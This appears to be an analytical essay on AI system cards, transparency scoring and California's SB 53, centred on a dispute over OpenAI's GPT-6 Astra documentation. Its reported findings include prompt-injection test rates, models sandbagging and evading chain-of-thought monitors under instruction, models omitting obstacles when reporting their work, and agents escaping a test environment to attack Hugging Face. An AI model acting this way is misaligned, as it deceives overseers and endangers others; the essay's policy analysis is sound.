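With two attempts, this comes to 59%. A second attempt could therefore add more than the whole reported gain without any improvement in the model. The formula overstates the effect, because a real model gets some questions wrong every time, but scores from one attempt and from several are still not comparable. The number of questions also matters. On a 50-question test, 14 percentage points is seven answers, and the newer of two equally good models could come out that far ahead by luck about one time in ten.

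The tools and prompts can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

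Weak elicitation of a dangerous capability makes a model look safer than it is. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, praises OpenAI's card for the earlier o1 model for stating that its risk tests gave only a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

A reader also has to know which version the testers used. OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model as GPT-5.5 but uses far more computing power for each answer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the card's comparisons include GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro but not GPT-5.4 Pro. Without it, readers can't tell how much of GPT-5.5 Pro's lead comes from a better model and how much from the extra computing power. The o1 card had a related problem. OpenAI admitted that it had tested a nearly final version and that the one customers got might perform differently.

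It matters who ran the test because the developer benefits from certain results. A high programming score attracts customers, and a low biology score may spare the company expensive safeguards. The experts' 36% needs the same scrutiny, since specialists with a library and a week would presumably do better than biologists answering from memory in an afternoon.

An outsider would need the questions, the prompts, the marking scheme and the same version of the model to repeat the test. Developers have a good reason not to publish all of this, because later models may train on the published answers and ruin the test. A developer can avoid this by using questions that an outside group keeps private and can put to several companies' models.

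Anthropic's Firefox result for Mythos Preview comes closer to this standard, because Anthropic disclosed the number of attempts, what the model started from and how few flaws its successes relied on. But few people outside Anthropic could repeat the test, because it requires access to the model.

Two more results from the GPT-5.5 card show how much the apparent size of an improvement depends on how the developer reports it. OpenAI tested the model on conversations in which users had reported false statements. The model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each answer. OpenAI gave both figures, but the 23% alone would have suggested a much larger improvement.

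The other result concerns prompt injection, the kind of attack that CAISI used in its hijacking tests. GPT-5.4 passed 99.8% of the tests and GPT-5.5 passed 96.3%, so the failure rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI didn't describe exactly what it was measuring, and thinks 99.8% is too high for a realistic test. If he is right, a company can learn little from this increase about how often attacks on its own email assistant would succeed.

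### The AI Transparency Atlas

The Stanford index covers only large developers. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, also looked at 100 model cards on Hugging Face. They recorded whether each card covered each of 11 topics in detail, only mentioned it or left it out.

More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its test scores and the computing power it needs. About 65% included something on safety evaluation, and about 60% on bias and on uses the model is not meant for. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can explain the model's answers. According to a caption in the paper, coverage of safety-critical topics is "often" below 50%, but among the figures in the text only interpretability is that low. The bigger problem is that the cards frequently mentioned safety, bias and limitations but rarely went into detail.

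The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model, so someone comparing cards can't rely on finding the same heading in each.

Mamirov and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 100 cards or who rated them, so it is hard to know how well the percentages represent the rest of the site. A missing section also isn't always a fault, since some models have little need for it. For example, a small model that sorts photographs of leaves has little need for a section on cyberattacks.

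An automated process scored a separate set of 50 models. A search service collected public documents about each model, then three language models rated how well the documents covered each item, with the majority deciding. The whole process cost less than $3. Safety tests and severe risks together made up 45% of the score. Documentation of deceptive behaviour was worth four points per model, and the 50 models together missed 148 of the 200 points available.

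The survey costs little enough to repeat every month. But the researchers report no comparison with human raters, so nobody knows how often the three language models were all wrong at once. The framework also needs to be made consistent, because the text gives 23 items while the table of weights lists 36.

This method gave xAI about 80%, against 14 out of 100 in the Stanford index. The gap is partly explained by what each team reviewed. The Stanford team scored Grok 3 and asked many questions about data, computing power and use. Mamirov and colleagues gave most weight to safety and reviewed documentation from after xAI had begun publishing test results on refusals and weapons. xAI could reasonably seem open to a customer who wants to know whether Grok helps with cyberattacks, but not to an author who wants to know whether it was trained on her books.

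### Why page counts mislead

System cards have become very long. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 in 2025 had 124 pages, and its card for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had 319. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 recent model and system cards and supporting material, totaling about 476,000 words. They found that the system cards average about 30,700 words, or two hours of steady reading, and that Anthropic's are the longest. OpenAI's longest is the card for GPT-6 Astra, at about 28,000 words according to the paper's companion website.

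Length does matter somewhat, because a developer can't report fifty tests properly on two pages. Mowshowitz found the GPT-5.5 card thin after reading Anthropic's, and wasn't confident that the tests in it would have revealed a new dangerous capability.

A document's length doesn't show what it covers. The Mythos Preview card has far more on the model's welfare than on hacking, and even a journalist writing about Fable 5's hidden limit missed the card's disclosure of it. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation, but the much shorter Grok 4 card already included that model's virology results, which were among the most important findings any developer published in 2025.

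Developers also divide their material differently. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a short model card, a separate report on severe risks and a supplement on methods. Samadi thinks such a set can be clearer than one long report if readers can navigate it, but many people will see only the card. Meta put its case for Muse Spark, released in April 2026, into a single report with a clear line of reasoning. Before safeguards, the model probably reached Meta's high-risk category for chemistry and biology. Meta then described the safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable for use in its own app. Readers can dispute any of these steps, which they couldn't do if Meta had published only its conclusion.

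Even when two cards report the same test, the companies may have used different tools, settings or selections of questions. Mowshowitz would like every laboratory to run all the tests that any of them runs, which would make the cards even longer but much easier to compare.

Short summaries can leave out details that readers need to compare models fairly. To make the cards easier to compare, Campsie and colleagues condensed each one to the size of a Pokémon card. The summary for GPT-6 Astra shows only the higher of its two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 99.9. Both scores are genuine, but the lower one, 62.7, is the one to compare with a rival's score on the standard harness.

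### Does the scoring reward paperwork?

A sceptic can argue that a transparency score mostly measures how much effort a company puts into filling in forms. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 in the Stanford index, and those that left the work to the researchers averaged 25. IBM, which scored highest, copied the format of the team's sample answers almost throughout. The researchers disclose that the Stanford centre behind the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these had no effect on the scores.

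IBM got full marks on risks, while Anthropic and OpenAI got 60%. Wan and colleagues quote seven risk results from IBM's report, all between 0.81 and 0.87, for categories such as violence, discrimination and substance abuse. None of the categories is specific to cyberattack or biological weapons. The results are also for Granite 3.0, although the model under review was Granite 3.3. They may be adequate for a small model meant for business use, but a reader would learn no more about severe risks from them than from Anthropic's card.

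Some points are also very easy to earn. All 13 companies got one for publishing a change log. OpenAI got it in the same year that it admitted its release notes had included too little information about an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

The researchers' best reply is that asking companies for information leads them to disclose more. IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer reported a cost of $7–8 million for its own. No other company in the index disclosed a cost. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their models' weights from theft, and the researchers credit the index with prompting some of them to do so.

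There is also some evidence that companies willing to write their own reports are more open anyway. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on public material, such as code, weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the one in the full scores, so writing a report probably accounts for much of the difference in full scores, though not all of it.

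Mamirov and colleagues accept that a company could write its documents to raise its score. They reply that their method gives less credit for vague statements than for detailed ones, and that comparison with competitors would expose selective disclosure. The first reply is only a partial answer, because a language model can judge whether a paragraph is detailed but not whether the developer ran the tests it describes. The Stanford team didn't rerun companies' tests either, so IBM would still have scored 95 if it had reported 0.95 for violence instead of 0.86.

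## GPT-6 Astra and California's SB 53: documentation required by law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish certain documents by the time they release a model. The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 had no such deadline. California can now fine a developer that publishes too little, in addition to the low score the developer would get in the Stanford index.

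In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit AI industry watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, most recently with its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had published a detailed system card for Astra the day it released the model. But the law also requires large developers to follow their own published policies on severe risks, and the Midas Project argued that the card lacked ratings OpenAI had promised in its policy.

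### Who has to publish, and when

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The Act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train the original model and another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

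OpenAI declined to write a system card for GPT-4.1 because it had better models. That reason doesn't work under SB 53, because a model above the law's computing threshold stays above it even when better models appear. But the threshold counts the operations used in training rather than measuring what the model can do, so a developer that finds a way to train an equally dangerous model with fewer operations can stay below it. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might also become dangerous, and left them to future laws. Outsiders also rarely know how much computing a developer used. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology has to review the definitions and consider whether anyone but the developer can verify which companies the law covers.

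Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| What the developer must produce | Which developers | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large | The public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days |
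| A basic transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | By the time of deployment |
| Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Large | The public | By the time of deployment |
| A summary of risks from using its models internally | Large | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |

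The basic transparency report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

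A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, even if the developer calls it a preview. A three-week wait like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card would now break the law if the model was above the threshold. A limited release like that of Mythos Preview would probably count as deployment too, because Anthropic's Glasswing partners used the model to repair their own software, although the public had no access.

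The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. This covers hired testers and probably the anonymous models on Chatbot Arena. A company could try to claim the exemption for a release it labels "experimental", but it would be hard to argue that paying subscribers were given access mainly to test the model.

Each large developer also explains in its own framework how it decides whether an update is substantial enough to need a new report. This leaves the company a good deal of freedom. OpenAI had similar freedom when it judged that an update that made GPT-4o flatter users was too subtle to announce.

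### A summary of risks, not an account of capabilities

SB 53 doesn't require a general description of what a model can do. The legislature wrote in its findings that public trust would benefit from information about frontier capabilities, but the closest item in the required transparency report is a list of intended uses. If the law had existed in 2020 and covered GPT-3, OpenAI could have complied without mentioning that the model could write Python.

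A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

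This definition may not cover a cyberattack in which a criminal directs each step and uses the model as an assistant, however much damage the attack does. It doesn't cover GPT-4o's flattering responses or Grok 4's deceptive ones. A developer also doesn't have to count information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere.

The law doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or how to report them. A company could publish a summary that leaves out the prompts, the number of attempts and the tools, all of which a reader needs to interpret a score. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

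A developer may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is stricter than the Seoul commitments, which let a company withhold information without telling anyone.

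Only California's attorney general can sue for the fines, which depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The clause on fines covers only large developers, so a smaller company that fails to publish its basic report breaks the law but doesn't seem to face a fine under it.

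### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed, and the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses that framework, its older safety policy, to rate models as High or Critical in certain fields. According to the card, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

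OpenAI put this finding first in the list of main points, which it also published separately that day as *Safety overview* (2026). Customers didn't have to search the full card for it, the way they had to for Claude Fable 5's hidden limit.

Before the release, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that advanced cybersecurity work would at first be open only to a group of testers, and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. As with Mythos Preview, the developer disclosed a dangerous capability but restricted who could use it.

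Some results in the card favour Astra. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks in a simulation, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In prompt injection tests, the share of hidden instructions that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Zvi Mowshowitz thought a similar figure for GPT-5.4 was too high for a realistic test, and the same doubt applies here.

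OpenAI also reported that Astra had become harder to monitor. The company looks for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning. Astra had more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write incriminating things in it. When testers told it to underperform on an evaluation, it did so undetected, and when they told it to carry out sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to misbehave. It thought Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall.

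Another section covers how OpenAI uses Astra internally, which SB 53 does not require the company to report publicly. OpenAI encrypts saved versions of the model, monitors every session in which Astra uses tools, and runs alignment tests that can block internal use. It had paused work that didn't meet these rules.

OpenAI has kept a dated change log at the top of the card. On 9 September it added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had originally set up wrongly. It also added an appendix that day on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The log is much closer to what Ethan Mollick asked for than OpenAI's 2025 release notes were, although it mainly records changes to the document rather than to the model.

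### What the Midas Project said was missing

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it said was its framework for the purposes of SB 53. The document lists four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections; and loss of control. It also describes risk tiers from 1 to 3, with 3 the most dangerous.

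The Midas Project analyzed three releases after May: the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and Astra in September. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to any of them. The Midas Project added that the ratings OpenAI did publish, under its Preparedness Framework, include no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI had itself been warning about that danger after its agents broke out of a test environment in July.

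OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new framework explained how its practices fitted specific legal requirements. OpenAI had described the two frameworks in much the same way when it introduced the new one in May. On this view, the Preparedness ratings in the cards were the risk assessments, and OpenAI didn't have to repeat them in another format.

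### Do the cards match the framework?

OpenAI wrote in the framework that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it never plainly promised to publish a tier number for every model. Nolan and Forlini overstate this when they describe the framework as a commitment to give each new model a tier in all four categories.

The strength of the complaint also differs a lot between categories:

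| Category in the May framework | Does OpenAI define tiers? | The closest information in the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes | High for GPT-5.6, Critical for Astra |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | High for GPT-5.6, in biology and chemistry |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No comparable rating |
| Loss of control | Yes, but mostly exploratory | GPT-5.6 below High in AI self-improvement; Astra's alignment and monitoring tests |

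Readers lost very little information about cyberattack. A model reaches Tier 3 if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. OpenAI's explanation of Astra's Critical rating describes nearly the same ability, so a reader who compared the two documents would place Astra in Tier 3.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in that family as High for biological and chemical risk. Tier 2 in the new framework means a model can meaningfully help a beginner create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's High level probably corresponds to Tier 2, but the company didn't clarify this, though it could have done so in one sentence.

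The complaint is weakest on manipulation. OpenAI had written in the framework that its approach to this risk was still exploratory, and that monitoring use after release might work better than testing the model beforehand. It defined no tiers for manipulation, so it had none to assign. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation either. OpenAI also wrote the framework for the European Union's rules, which is probably why it covers manipulation.

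The Midas Project has a good case on loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and it did not qualify that statement with "where appropriate". The Preparedness Framework partly covers the risk through its category for AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up the development of further models. But a model can also escape its operators' control without improving itself, and the framework's ratings have no category for that.

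The Astra card does contain evidence about it. In the May framework, a Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers told it to. To assign a tier, OpenAI would have had to decide whether "sometimes" was close enough to "reliably". OpenAI had also written that it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule this out. The card therefore gives readers the test findings but not OpenAI's conclusion from them, which is what a company has to act on.

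### Which reading fits the law?

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and to publish summaries of the assessments it conducted under that framework, including the results. Because OpenAI named the May document as its framework, the Midas Project can argue that OpenAI should report the results in that document's terms. OpenAI also warned there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, which makes it harder to treat an assessment under the Preparedness Framework as an assessment under the May document.

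OpenAI can reply that the law prescribes no format, and that the May document says both frameworks together describe its practices. This reading seems reasonable for cyberattack and biology, because readers can learn from the ratings in the cards roughly what they would have learned from the tiers. It works less well for loss of control, where OpenAI would have to show that the alignment and monitoring tests were the promised assessment, or that using the tiers wasn't practicable. The second claim is possible, since OpenAI had called most of those tiers exploratory, but if using them wasn't practicable, it could easily have said so in the card.

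The Midas Project may have looked for the tiers in the wrong document. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it documents its results in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it equates with California's transparency report, and that it "also" publishes details in system cards. This suggests that the report and the system cards are separate documents. If the tiers are in the report, SB 53 would still require OpenAI to post that report on its website. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI published one.

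If a court agreed with the Midas Project and treated each release as one violation, the most OpenAI could owe would be $3 million. The case matters more for its effect on how companies write their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies choose their own rules under SB 53 and then have to follow them. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" may be OpenAI's best defence, and other companies can copy it into their own frameworks.

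### An earlier complaint and a later card

The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, over a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. That dispute was about safeguards rather than missing ratings. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI answered that its Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards only when a high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability.

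OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI therefore explained the rule in the same report in which it said it had followed it. It is hard to hold a company to its policy if the company can decide what the policy means at each release. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but it is unclear when a clarification counts as such a change.

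In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with a joint system card. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ratings from the card that again use the Preparedness levels. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model it had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, and Mowshowitz credited the company for admitting this.

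It is unconfirmed whether the card also assigns the tiers from the May framework. The self-improvement rating supplies part of the missing information on loss of control, since self-improvement is the only area where OpenAI doesn't call its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and that both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Mowshowitz thinks chain-of-thought monitoring will soon be of little value where it matters most. If he is right, readers need OpenAI's overall judgment on loss of control even more than they did in September.

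### The state's lawsuit and the models nobody had released

California is investigating OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the start of October (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

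California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled the public about how safely it tests its models. The state's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), and the front page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the same two. Unfair competition law also covers unlawful practices in general, so the state could in principle use it to raise violations of other laws. The state has taken no known public action on the missing risk tiers.

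The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, two defendants would owe only $400,000 in total, but they would owe far more if it counted each misled customer as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and is asking for court orders to change how the company works, which could cost OpenAI much more than the penalties.

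OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the July attack and strengthened its safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

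The lawsuit shows a limit of any rule that ties documentation to release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that no customer could use, so no transparency report was due. The discovery position doesn't help either, because the public can't discover what a model does while it is still inside the company, even if the model can reach the public's computers. OpenAI has argued that AI becomes safer when many people have it and can build up society's defences, but that argument doesn't apply to a model only the company can use. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders comparing this process to the way seat belts and traffic laws made cars safer.

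SB 53 does cover internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't find out what OpenAI filed in the summer of 2026.

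The duty to report incidents has a high threshold. A critical safety incident means one of four things:

- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

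If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But an attack by hundreds of agents on another company might not have to be reported at all if it injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage. The last definition could cover some of what OpenAI's agents did, depending on whether they deceived OpenAI and what that deception showed about the danger.

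The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The state also complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state's account is accurate, the attorney general had not obtained what he needed from either the confidential reports or the published system cards, even though SB 53 had been in force for most of the year.

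### Informing regulators or informing the public

The European Union relies much more on confidential documentation. Under Article 53 of its AI Act, a developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The developer must also give companies that build the model into their own products the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations, and must publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models have stricter duties on severe risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

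Unlike California, the EU requires developers to provide an account of what a model can and can't do, but only to regulators and business customers. A software firm that builds a medical assistant on a model gets this information, while the hospital that buys the assistant has to rely on what the firm passes on.

OpenAI's May framework is a public summary of a safety policy that the company maintains under the Code of Practice, detailed commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI also promises to consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and sooner if something undermines its reasons for thinking a model safe. It won't update a report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. California doesn't require similar reviews for a model that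 stays the same, so a transparency report there can go out of date when somebody finds a better way to prompt the model.

Confidentiality lets a developer tell a regulator things it shouldn't publish. A regulator that wants to know whether testers tried hard enough to elicit hacking skills needs to see their prompts and tools, but those would also help an attacker. A company may also be more candid in private, because competitors can't quote its bad results in their advertising. California's legislature gave public safety as its reason for keeping the internal-use summaries secret, and a description of how a model escaped a test environment could help another model escape a similar one.

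But confidentiality leaves the regulator to find every problem alone. The Midas Project was able to notice that the tiers were missing because OpenAI had published both the framework and the system cards. If OpenAI had sent them only to a government office, someone there would have had to compare them, understand why loss of control mattered and be willing to confront the company. Outsiders can also check published results against their own tests, which a regulator without technical staff may have to accept on the developer's word.

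SB 53's rule on redactions lets a developer combine the two methods. The public can read the risk level and learn what kind of detail is missing, and a regulator or court can later ask for the full version.

### Who checks the documents?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, studies how to put laws like SB 53 into practice. It describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may fix a bad policy in place if they act too early, but may act only after the harm has happened if they wait for good evidence. SB 53 is supposed to reduce this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

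The study concludes that California needs to strengthen the second half. It recommends building better capacity to evaluate models, making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing the state for AI that fully automates AI research. Its open questions include how detailed a company's framework should be, which is also the central issue in the Midas Project dispute. The answers will also matter in New York and Illinois, where SB 53 has inspired similar laws.

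Some of the study's contributors have since gone to work for the state or for companies the law regulates. One writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, another works for Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the project, has moved to OpenAI. The study discloses these moves, which also show that few people have the expertise to check these documents and that the companies can hire many of them.

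SB 53 gives California few ways to verify what developers report. The state can read the reports it receives, and employees who assess or manage serious risks can report dangers or violations to the attorney general without losing their jobs for it. But the law doesn't let the state run its own tests on a model, and it doesn't require an outside audit. A large developer has to disclose the extent to which it used third-party evaluators, but it is allowed to use none.

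An official who doubts a published result can therefore look for contradictions between documents, as the Midas Project did, or hope that an employee comes forward. If neither helps, the attorney general can investigate and could ask for the unredacted reports. Those would show what a company had removed, but not whether it had run its tests well.
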